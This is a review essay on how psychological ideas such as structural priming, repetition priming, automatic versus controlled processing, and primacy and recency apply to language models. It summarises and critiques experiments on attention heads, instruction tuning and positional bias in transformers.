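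Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models carry out a kind of error-driven learning while they read.

### Has the model simply learned that people repeat themselves?

One computational explanation for these findings is that people repeat structures, the repetition appears in text, and a model trained to predict text learns to expect it. Structural priming would then be a case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Both groups accept that description. Jumelet and colleagues also point out that human writing contains the inverse frequency effect, so a model could have learned it from the text.

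A good predictor of text might even show the inverse frequency effect without any mechanism like human implicit learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all writers use the prepositional form more often than the other half. With a verb that usually takes the double-object form, the first group uses the prepositional form 30% of the time and the second group 10%. With a verb that usually takes the prepositional form, the figures are 90% and 70%. A reader who sees the first verb in the prepositional form should be 75% sure that the writer belongs to the first group, because $0.3/(0.3+0.1)=0.75$. After seeing the second verb in that form, the reader should be only 56% sure, because $0.9/(0.9+0.7)\approx 0.56$. The unexpected sentence is stronger evidence of the writer's habits, so it should change the reader's expectations more. One could call this process error-driven, because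 the reader responds to surprise. But we then can't use the effect to tell whether a model works like a human learner or just predicts human writers well.

Some direct evidence suggests that training text matters. Sinclair and colleagues also tested two older recurrent networks whose training sentences had been shuffled, and found no notable priming. A network that never sees consecutive sentences can't learn that their forms tend to match. But these networks also differed from the transformers in architecture, which may explain the lack of priming instead. Jumelet and colleagues suggest training models on text whose statistics the researchers control. If a model showed the inverse frequency effect after training on text that didn't contain it, the effect would have to come from something other than the text.

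Priming across languages rules out the simplest version of the computational account, in which a model learns which particular word patterns follow each other. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found such priming in transformers in most of the cross-language experiments it covered. Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained 16 small models from scratch, each on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025). Each stretch of training text was in a single language, so the models never saw a sentence in one language followed by a sentence in the other, apart from stray English in the other languages' data.

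Even so, Dutch primes affected English targets and vice versa. In one English-Dutch model, stable priming appeared within 600 training steps of the first Dutch text. These models must represent something the two languages' structures share, although they could still have learned from ordinary text that structures repeat.

The effect was more robust when the target was in English, whichever language the model had learned first. Psychologists had seen a similar asymmetry in bilingual people and attributed it to the order in which the languages were learned. But English was nearly always the second language in those studies, and the model results led Arnett and colleagues to propose that English itself, rather than learning order, may explain the asymmetry in people.

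### Newer models and generated text

All of these experiments measured the probability of sentences the researchers had written. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven newer base models generate the rest of sentences such as "The student sent the…". Every model used each form more often after a matching prime than after the opposite form, an unrelated sentence or no prime at all.

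The inverse frequency effect held only when priming was measured as relative change, because the rarer double-object form had the larger relative increase but the prepositional form had the larger absolute one. For example, if one form rises from 2% of completions to 4% and another from 10% to 15%, the first doubles, but the second gains more completions. A difference between log-probabilities measures relative change, so the earlier studies would have counted the first as the stronger effect.

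In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) had sixteen Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, take over one speaker's turns in 707 human dialogues. Eberstadt broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a verb phrase can consist of a verb and a noun phrase", and counted how many rules from the previous turn the model reused. All sixteen models reused more rules from the previous turn than from an unrelated one, and the difference was larger for rarer rules.

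In Eberstadt's data, model size made little difference to the inverse frequency effect, although Zhou, Frank and McCoy predicted that the effect would be stronger in larger models. The coefficient for rarity, which is more negative when rare rules have a larger advantage, was −0.50 in the 70-billion-parameter base Llama and −0.47 in the 1-billion-parameter one. This is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because a reply also shares a topic with the turn before it, and rare rules may be tied to particular topics.

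When Eberstadt compared replies containing equally many grammatical rules, instruct models, which had received further training, reused fewer rules from the previous turn than base models did. Without this control, the instruct models reused more, which looks like stronger priming, but their replies also contained more grammatical structure of every kind.

### Inside the model

The most direct evidence about models' internal parts comes from Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They gave Llama models prompts of several sentences with the same verb and structure, and recorded the model's internal vector at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged this vector over ten prompts, then added the average to the model's vector at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime.

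This was enough to reproduce priming from layer 15 of 40 onwards in Llama-2-13B. Vectors from prepositional sentences raised the preference for the prepositional form with all 22 verbs, and vectors from double-object sentences lowered it. The researchers also found a direction in the vectors that encoded the prime verb's preference. When they reversed a verb's value along this direction, the verb's influence on the next sentence also reversed.

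But the added vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. The more a prime verb favoured the prepositional form, the further its vector pushed the model towards that form, which is the opposite of the effect. The vectors did contain information about how unexpected the prime was, and editing that information changed the model's preferences, but adding a vector did not make the model use it correctly. The authors compare the added vector to residual activation and suspect that the error-driven part of priming needs a different mechanism. They took vectors only at the verb, so the missing part may be at a later word.

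If they are right, "structural priming" covers at least two processes in these models, as some psychologists believe it does in people. But the experiment shows only that adding a vector is enough to cause priming. It doesn't identify the attention heads that normally cause it, or show that ablating them would remove priming and leave the model's grammar intact.

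## Repetition priming: automatic and controlled processing in language models

People recognise and classify a word faster if they have seen it recently, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. Unlike structural priming, it depends on seeing the same word again. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) found that repeated words affect base models and instruct models differently. They explain the difference with a distinction psychologists drew in the 1970s between automatic processes and those that need attention.

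### Automatic and controlled processing in people

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, describe experiments in which people memorised up to four characters and then looked for them in a rapid series of 20 displays. When a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, people missed more targets the more characters they had to remember or look at. When the targets were always digits and the distractors always consonants, the number of characters made almost no difference.

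Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were using two kinds of process. A controlled process needs attention, so a person can run only about one at a time, but can adopt or change it quickly. An automatic process needs no attention and starts nearly every time its trigger appears. It takes long practice to develop and is then hard to change or suppress.

In one experiment, four people practised finding nine consonants among nine others for 2,100 trials, and then the two sets swapped roles. After the swap, people found fewer targets than they had as beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to a hit rate of 90%, which had taken about 900 the first time.

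Ren and Wang look for two signs of the distinction between automatic and controlled priming in language models. They expect automatic priming to stay the same regardless of lag (the number of other words between a word and its repetition) and to survive a change of context, while controlled priming should fade with lag and depend on context.

These signatures don't follow directly from the 1977 theory, which distinguishes the two kinds of process by attention, load, practice and resistance to change. In that theory, even an automatic process can depend on context, as when a red light makes a driver brake but makes a pedestrian stop walking. In a footnote, Shiffrin and Schneider suggest that recent use might make an automatic process easier to trigger, perhaps because related information is still in short-term memory. This benefit should fade with lag as short-term memories fade, so someone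 could use the original theory to predict that automatic priming is sensitive to lag.

### The same noun four times

Ren and Wang tested seven pairs of base and instruct models, plus the instruct model Phi-4. The models sorted nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" into living and nonliving. Each of 182 target nouns appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns between appearances. The prompt kept the earlier nouns together with the model's answers to them. For each appearance $i$, Ren and Wang calculated

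$$\text{margin}_i=\log P(\text{correct})-\log P(\text{incorrect}),\qquad \text{priming}_i=\text{margin}_i-\text{margin}_1$$

Positive priming means that repetition made the model favour the correct answer more strongly. Negative priming is called interference.

In a second experiment, the models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his…", for which "rash" is one of many plausible endings. Each of 21 target words ended four different sentences, and Ren and Wang measured how much its log-probability rose. The table shows the change from the first to the fourth appearance in both experiments.

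| Model | Classification, base | Classification, instruct | Completion, base | Completion, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | +4.12 | +1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | +3.24 | +1.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | +3.71 | +1.85 |
| Phi-4 14B | not tested | +3.80 | not tested | +1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
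| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |

These are large effects. In classification, even the smallest gain among the base models, 5.04, multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150. None of the base models showed a reliable effect of lag in either experiment.

In classification, priming declined with lag in six of the eight instruct models, and five of these declines remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Llama 3's instruct version, each additional intervening noun lowered the margin by 0.30, or about four units between lags of 1 and 15. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition reduced the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 60. In the completion experiment, priming declined with lag in all eight instruct models, and six of these declines were significant after correction.

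Within the Qwen family, the larger the instruct model, the less it gained from repetition. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Phi-4 is as large as the biggest Qwen model but had the largest classification gain of any instruct model. Ren and Wang don't claim that size explains the differences between families.

They also ran both tasks on people. Forty participants classified ten of the nouns, and their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds over the four appearances. The speed-up was smaller at longer lags but never became interference. In the completion task, 38 other participants produced the target word 11.2% of the time without having seen it before and 41.7% after three exposures. At the longest lag, the figure was still 19.8%.

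Ren and Wang call this a hybrid profile, because people are sensitive to lag like the instruct models but always benefit from repetition like the base models. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models matched human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. But on this task, which kind of model is more human-like depends on whether one looks at lag or interference. People also fit neither category, which casts some doubt on the two signatures, because Shiffrin and Schneider devised the categories to describe people.

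### Removing the answers, swapping the labels and ablating heads

Ren and Wang next replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots, so that a noun recurred without its answer. The base models' average gain fell to 0.70, about 15% of the full effect, so most of the original gain depended on the earlier answers. Seven of the eight instruct models now showed interference, with averages between −1.26 and −4.84. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which gained 2.49 at a lag of 1 and lost 2.97 at a lag of 7.

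The dots make the interference hard to interpret. After several trials answered with dots, the most likely continuation is more dots, and "living" and "nonliving" may share what little probability remains. The margin might have shrunk for a new noun too, in which case repetition would not be the cause.

In another test, the models learned to answer A for living things and B for nonliving things, or the reverse. After the models had seen 20 nouns three times each, Ren and Wang swapped the letters, gave eight warm-up trials and compared the old nouns with 20 new ones. The base version of Llama 3 had an average margin of 5.02 for old nouns and 4.02 for new ones. Three of the seven base models showed a significant advantage for old nouns, and the other four showed a positive but non-significant one. No instruct model showed significant transfer.

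The base models can't have gained this advantage by copying the old letter, which was now wrong. Ren and Wang conclude that part of these models' priming is tied to the word itself. But the models may instead have retrieved the old letter and applied the swap to it.

The results for the new nouns point to a problem with the main experiment. Llama 3's margin was 0.98 when the original nouns first appeared, but 4.02 for new nouns at the end of the session. The comparison is rough because the nouns and letter assignments differed, but it suggests that a base model improves a lot just from examples of the task.

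In the main experiment, Ren and Wang cleared the prompt before each target's first appearance, so the first measurement had no examples before it, while the fourth followed 6 to 48 earlier trials, depending on the lag. Part of the "priming" may therefore be practice at the task. Instruct models, which have already learned to follow instructions, would gain less from practice, which might partly explain their smaller effects. In the base models, practice could also hide a decline in priming at longer lags, because longer lags supply more examples. Comparing a repeated noun with a new noun at the same point in the prompt would show how much of the effect is due to repetition.

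The clearest result comes from the ablation test, in which Ren and Wang ranked attention heads by how well their attention to a noun's earlier appearances predicted priming, then disabled the top ten.

| Model | Intact | Top ten heads ablated | Ten random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | +6.89 | +2.62 | +6.12 |
| Llama 3 instruct | +2.05 | +1.97 | +2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | +5.52 | +1.84 | +5.21 |
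| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | +2.31 | +2.14 | +2.25 |

In the base models, ten heads account for roughly two-thirds of the effect. One would expect this of heads that retrieve earlier material, whether or not the process is automatic. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which ablating induction heads removed most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

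The result for the instruct models is weaker evidence. In these models, attention to earlier appearances hardly correlated with priming (absolute correlation below 0.12), so ranking heads by that correlation may have selected ten that don't affect priming. Instruct models may still retrieve earlier answers through other heads. It would also help to know whether the base models could still classify new nouns after the ablation.

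### What the distinction predicted

The 1977 theory does not imply that processing should be automatic in base models and controlled in instruct models. Ren and Wang used these terms to describe lag results they already had. But they could then use the terms to derive predictions that might have proved false. The lag pattern should recur in another task, as it did in sentence completion. Priming in base models, but not in instruct models, should also survive removing the answers and swapping the labels.

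These predictions had mixed success. The base models kept some priming without the answers, but the effect shrank by 85%, which makes it hard to describe as independent of context. The instruct models lost their positive priming, as expected, but the effect also became negative. If a controlled process merely lacks the context it needs, the gain should disappear, not reverse. Ren and Wang propose that the model treats the incomplete context as evidence against its earlier answer, but they don't derive this from the theory.

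The theory can predict either harm or benefit for old nouns after the label swap, depending on which kind of automatic process we assume. When Shiffrin and Schneider swapped their targets and distractors, people's automatic responses persisted and made them worse than beginners. If a base model had an automatic response of "A" to "tiger", it should likewise do worse on old nouns than on new ones, but it did better. Shiffrin and Schneider also allow automatic processes that activate information without producing a response, so the theory can accommodate this result too.

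Their other criteria might even reverse the labels. By these criteria, controlled processes quickly reach a stable level of performance, while automatic ones improve gradually, sometimes over thousands of trials. The base version of Llama 3 gained 3.94 by the noun's second appearance, 6.82 by the third and 6.89 by the fourth, so it levelled off almost at once. Its instruct version was still improving. Counting pretraining as the relevant practice would not separate the base models from the instruct models, because both went through it.

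Load is the most important criterion in the original work. A later review by Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, also suggests defining automatic processing by capacity limits and control. A closer test would therefore give the models a second task at the same time. If the distinction applies, the second task should disrupt priming in the instruct models and leave it mostly intact in the base models.

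### Have instruct models learned to avoid repetition?

Ren and Wang themselves suggest, as an alternative, that further training may have taught instruct models to avoid repetition in general. This is possible. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), engineers trained a model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was free of repetition, and the model repeated itself much less afterwards.

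Some avoidance develops even without such training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) considers the theory that certain attention heads form to counteract other heads that copy earlier words too readily. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked this process during the pretraining of the Pythia base models. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is Mary. Early in training, the models more often chose the repeated name, John. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Later, a head that suppresses the repeated name became active, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

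When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature version of this head into the early model, it produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement, depending on model size. Further training might therefore strengthen a form of suppression that base models already have, although nobody has shown that such heads cause the interference Ren and Wang found.

Avoidance explains interference more naturally than controlled processing does. It also fits part of the test with the dots, where interference was strongest at the shortest lag in five of the eight instruct models. Repetition is most noticeable when it is recent, so a tendency to avoid it might well weaken as the lag grows.

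The main results fit the avoidance explanation less well. If avoidance fades with distance, instruct models should benefit more from repetition at longer lags, but they benefited less. The completion task requires the model to give the same word as its answer repeatedly, so interference should be greatest there if instruct models simply avoid repeating words. Yet all eight showed positive priming, including Mistral and the largest Qwen model, which had shown interference in classification. Avoiding repeated words wouldn't favour the wrong answer in classification, because "living" and "nonliving" both recur constantly. The interference there would require instruct models to avoid giving the same answer to the same question, which is a more specific habit.

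One could combine the two ideas: instruct models benefit from retrieving earlier answers, this benefit fades with lag, and avoidance counteracts it. This account would fit most of the results, but only because the strength and duration of each process are free to vary.

Other explanations do not require controlled processing or avoidance. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that as instruction training proceeds, models first rely more on their context and then less. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loss when the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, is applied. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that few training instructions depended on text supplied by the user, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the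 user's words less weight.

Ren and Wang used a chat template for the instruct models but not for the base models. A loss of context awareness could explain why instruct models gained less from repetition, though not why some got worse. Running the instruct models without the template would be a simple check.

The loss is not general, however. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), instruction training makes models better at learning arbitrary labels from examples, but worse at accepting labels that contradict the usual meaning of the words.

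Ren and Wang acknowledge that finding the cause would require models saved at each stage of further training. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models from different stages to study repetition loops, in which a model gets stuck producing the same text. Supervised training on example answers substantially changed the internal patterns associated with looping, while training on rewards mostly changed how the model used the existing patterns. The same method might show which stage weakens repetition priming.

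### Images that "prime" cooperation

Researchers also use "priming" for effects that have little to do with repeated words. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested six models that accept images, all from 2024 or early 2025, on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both lose more if both defect than if both cooperate. Each model was given the rules and a picture of someone being either kind or aggressive.

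Qwen 2.5 VL defected in about 60 of 200 rounds after kind pictures and 77 after aggressive ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures were 3 and 14, while Llama 3.2 defected about 159 times after both. If a picture works by activating the idea of kindness or aggression, a kind picture should reduce defection. But Pixtral-12B defected 74 times without a picture, 126 times after kind pictures and 147 times after aggressive ones, so adding any picture changed its behaviour more than the picture's content did.

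Ong also coloured the payoff table. When mutual cooperation was green and mutual defection red, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 620 of 1,000 rounds, compared with 36 when the colours were reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly responded to the colours, although it had responded more strongly than Gemini to the pictures. If both tests measured a general susceptibility to priming, models that responded strongly to one should tend to respond strongly to the other, but these two models did not fit that pattern.

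A simpler explanation is that the models treated the images as part of the message. They may have taken a picture of an aggressive person as a clue about the opponent, and green as a sign of the recommended choice. Telling the models to ignore the picture clearly reduced the effect only in GPT-4o, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning made it non-significant in Qwen and Pixtral. To separate priming from interpretation, one could tell the models that the picture shows a previous player who has left the game. The picture should then still affect the choice if it primes the idea of aggression, but not if the models use it as information about the opponent.

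### Newly trained facts that "prime" unrelated answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, used the word "priming" for a side effect of training. They trained a model on a made-up text in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model was more likely to name vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. This training had changed the model's weights, so the text did not have to be in the prompt.

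They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model, 110 for each of 12 keywords, and trained on one text at a time. If $k$ is the keyword and $T_j$ is the beginning of an unrelated sentence on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", the priming score is

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k\mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k\mid T_j)}\right]$$

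Sun and colleagues measured eight properties of the texts before training and found that the best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text. Texts usually caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text.

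The relationship also held within individual keywords. There it can't be an artefact of low-probability words having more room to increase, because the 110 texts for a keyword share the same test sentences, so the denominator of the score is the same for all of them.

A correlation picked from eight candidates could be misleading, so Sun and colleagues tested it with an intervention. They took 48 of the texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. If low probability causes priming, the expanded texts should cause less of it. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The expansion changed the wording as well as the keyword's probability, but it reduced priming more than simple paraphrases or added logical consequences did.

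This prediction is more precise than any the distinction between automatic and controlled processing has yet produced for language models. It relies on a probability measured in the network, and psychology contributed little beyond the name. Sun and colleagues do note a parallel with the brain, where surprise helps trigger the storage of new memories. Surprising input also has stronger effects in structural priming, where this is called the inverse frequency effect.

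Sun and colleagues don't know why the keyword's probability predicts priming. One possible explanation is that surprising texts require larger changes to the model, which then affect its other answers. In PaLM-2, priming increased with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. When the team put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the keyword's probability predicted priming much less well. Surprise may therefore affect learning from a prompt and learning through training differently, even though researchers call both effects priming.

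## Primacy and recency: three explanations of why models neglect the middle of a long text

Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. People show a similar pattern when they recall lists, and researchers have borrowed the psychologists' terms, calling the advantage of the first items primacy and the advantage of the last items recency. The pattern in models might come from something like human memory, from what training required the models to retrieve, or from the way information moves through a transformer.

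### The serial position curve in people

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say as many as they can remember, in any order. The serial position curve shows the proportion of people who recall each word against its place in the list. It is high at both ends and low in the middle.

The traditional explanation involves two memory stores. People process the first few words of a list more thoroughly and transfer them to long-term memory, while the last few are still in short-term memory when recall begins. A distraction before recall should therefore remove recency but not primacy. Glanzer and Cunitz confirmed this in 1966 by making people count for half a minute before recalling the list.

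The psychologist John Anderson took a different approach, called rational analysis, in which the researcher starts from what people need memory for and works out which behaviour would best meet that need. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reviews how this approach explains the two ends of the curve. In news articles, emails and social media posts, something mentioned recently is more likely to come up again than something mentioned long ago, and human forgetting follows a similar curve. Favouring recent information is therefore a sensible use of a limited memory. A mathematical analysis from 2021 found that when every item on a list is equally likely to be needed, the best strategy is to start recalling at the beginning.

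### How strong the effect is in language models

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They varied that document's position and found that the models were most accurate when it came first or last. They called the drop in between "lost in the middle". According to why-how's *Why long-context models still get lost in the middle*, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% with no documents and lower when the answer was in the middle of 20 documents.

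In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages and placing the answer at five different positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Average of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish |
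|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The difference between the best and the worst of five scores can't be negative, so it will usually be above zero even in a model with no preference. With 500 questions, a gap of about two points could easily arise by chance. This test therefore shows little or no effect in the larger models.

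In other tests, some models did not neglect the middle. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about single facts accurately wherever the fact was, even when the text was close to the model's maximum input length. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that the same model and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. But Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve, and on questions that required an inference it fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

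In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent drops in accuracy. They placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of other text. When that text was made up of unanswered maths problems, four newer models scored between 16 and 56 percentage points lower with the problem in the middle than at the end. Three of the four scored nearly the same in both positions when the surrounding problems were solved, even at 64,000 tokens.

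These drops may have little to do with memory. If a prompt is full of unanswered problems, a model can easily solve the wrong one. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. They didn't test the beginning of the text, so their results show an advantage for the end rather than a U-shaped curve.

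Primacy and recency are not equally strong either. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that recency is usually stronger in large models reading natural text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models favoured the beginning and others the end, and the preference changed with text length and task.

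### What the names leave unexplained

Saying that a model shows primacy and recency describes its accuracy curve. It would also explain the curve if the model had something like the two human memory stores, but a transformer has no obvious counterpart to either. It doesn't rehearse the first items while reading later ones. It also doesn't keep only the last few items readily accessible, because self-attention gives the final position direct access to the keys and values of every earlier position.

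The analogy also gives no way to predict which models will show a flat curve, or on which tasks. A supporter of the memory explanation could say that GPT-5.2 has a better memory than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only after seeing the results. The tasks differ too, because a person in a free recall experiment has to produce the whole list, while a model in the 20-document test has to find one relevant passage and ignore the other 19.

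Research on human memory suggests a testable prediction that distracting text between the list and the question should weaken recency and spare primacy. Researchers have run a similar test on Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

### Deriving the curve from retrieval demands

Salvatore and colleagues apply rational analysis to language models. They propose that a model favours certain positions because it adapted to what it had to retrieve during training. For some text, the model needs information from anywhere earlier in the text, while for other text it mostly needs the most recent information.

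They tested this by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random initial weights, so the models had never seen ordinary text. Each model read lists of 64 random nouns and learned one of three tasks.

- In free recall, it had to output the whole list in any order, so every position was equally important.
- In running span, a cue at the end told it to output the last $n$ nouns, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 7. The last noun was therefore needed every time, the fourth from the end in 4 of 7 trials on average, and the seventh in only 1 of 7.
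- In the combined task, it had to do both.

Salvatore and colleagues measured how often a model recalled the item at each position and how often it recalled that item first.

| Training task | Accuracy across the list | Where recall began |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near perfect everywhere | Mostly at the beginning |
| Running span | Higher towards the end | Near the end |
| Combined, GPT-2 | U-shaped | Both ends |
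| Combined, Llama | Near perfect everywhere | Both ends |

The recency result follows from the training task, because the models learned best what they had to retrieve most often. The U-shaped curve in the combined task is more informative, since no part of that task favoured the beginning of the list.

They then replicated the U with a task closer to next-token prediction. The models read a list of symbols, saw a short stretch of it again, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. When the stretches came from all over the list, or mostly from near its end, the models performed about as well as the task allowed. The U appeared only when each trial combined these two ways of choosing stretches, and it was pronounced in both GPT-2 models but slight in Llama.

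"Primacy" has a narrower meaning in the free recall task than in the 2023 experiments. The models tended to start with the first nouns and continue in list order, but they recalled those nouns no better than the others, because they recalled nearly all of them. Rational analysis would explain this tendency if it were the best strategy for the task, as it is for people. But Salvatore and colleagues trained the models on randomly shuffled versions of the correct answer, to teach them that order didn't matter. Under the usual next-token objective, the best possible model would then give each of the 64 nouns an equal chance of coming first. This training doesn't reward a preference for the beginning, so the preference must have another cause.

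Salvatore and colleagues also think the demands are only part of the cause. They suspected that the causal mask, which lets a transformer read in only one direction, contributes too, and gave the free recall task to two other architectures. A recurrent network, which has no self-attention but also reads from left to right, recalled the first items almost perfectly, did worse on later ones, and usually began with the first. T5 is a transformer whose encoder lets every position in the list receive information from both directions. It was about equally accurate across the list and about equally likely to begin with any item, as the training objective implies it should be.

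They conclude from this comparison that primacy requires both a demand for long-range retrieval and one-directional processing. The evidence is suggestive, but the recurrent network and T5 differ in much more than direction. Training the same transformer with and without the causal mask would be a cleaner test.

The study shows that one simple mixture of demands is enough to produce the curve, but not that language models encounter this mixture in ordinary training. To show that, someone would have to measure how often real text requires information from each distance back, then predict the curve from those measurements. Anderson and others did this for human forgetting, but nobody appears to have done it for the 20-document test.

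The approach does suggest why larger models show less of the effect. Adapting to demands involves a trade-off only when capacity is limited, so a model that can retrieve everything need not neglect the middle. Llama, the largest of the three models, retrieved nearly everything in the combined task. By the same reasoning, the U-shaped curve should return when the task gets harder. Claude 4.5 Haiku's poor inferences in the middle of long texts would fit this account, although the reasoning came after the result.

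### Attention sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also looked for the internal cause of primacy, focusing on attention sinks. In many attention heads, most positions put most of their weight on the first token, even when it carries little meaning. One common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every position.

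To identify sinks, they calculated the average weight that a token at position $k$ receives from itself and all later positions in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{sink}(k)=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}$$

where $\alpha_{ik}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $k$. They counted a head as a sink if this average exceeded 0.8 for the first token. Then they disrupted the attention layers that contained such heads and repeated the memory tasks.

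In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, most of all for the first item. In running span, it didn't change significantly. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models got worse at every position and no longer showed any U-shaped curve, while Llama got worse only near the beginning.

This result is some evidence against the explanation that the sinks do nothing useful, which would have predicted no change in any task. But it doesn't show that sinks are a mechanism for primacy in particular. Disrupting them damaged recall of the whole list, so they seem to support long-range retrieval in general. Salvatore and colleagues addressed one objection by disrupting attention to other positions, which impaired recall only locally. But they disrupted whole layers, which also do other things, and running span may have survived because remembering at most seven recent items is easy.

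### Deriving the curve from masking and residual connections

A third explanation starts from the architecture and needs no assumptions about memory or retrieval demands. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, observed that with a causal mask, early tokens can influence the end of the text by more routes than later tokens can. The first token influences the last one directly and also through every token in between, since those already contain information from it. Each additional layer multiplies the number of routes. They proved that in a network made only of causal attention layers, under mild conditions on the weights, all the influence on every position eventually shifts to the first token as the number of layers grows.

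A text of four tokens is enough to show this. Suppose each position simply averages the information from itself and all earlier positions. The weights are then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\[2pt] \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\[2pt] \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

where row $i$ shows how much position $i$ takes from each token. After one layer, the last position contains a quarter of each token, so there is no bias. In the second layer, it averages the four positions again, but these are now mixtures. The first position consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is a third and the fourth is a quarter. The share of token 1 in the result is

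$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.521$$

The shares of the other three tokens are 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. This distribution shows strong primacy and no recency, so it doesn't match the U-shaped pattern in real models, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged.

Their theory leaves out the residual connections that carry each vector past the attention step. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, independently added them. If a share $\lambda$ of each layer's output comes from attention and the rest passes straight through, the weights for one layer become

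$$N=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda M$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, two layers give the following influence on the last position.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Half passed through | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

The second row is U-shaped. The last token now has the most influence because part of it has passed through both layers unmixed. The first token has the most routes, and the middle tokens have neither advantage.

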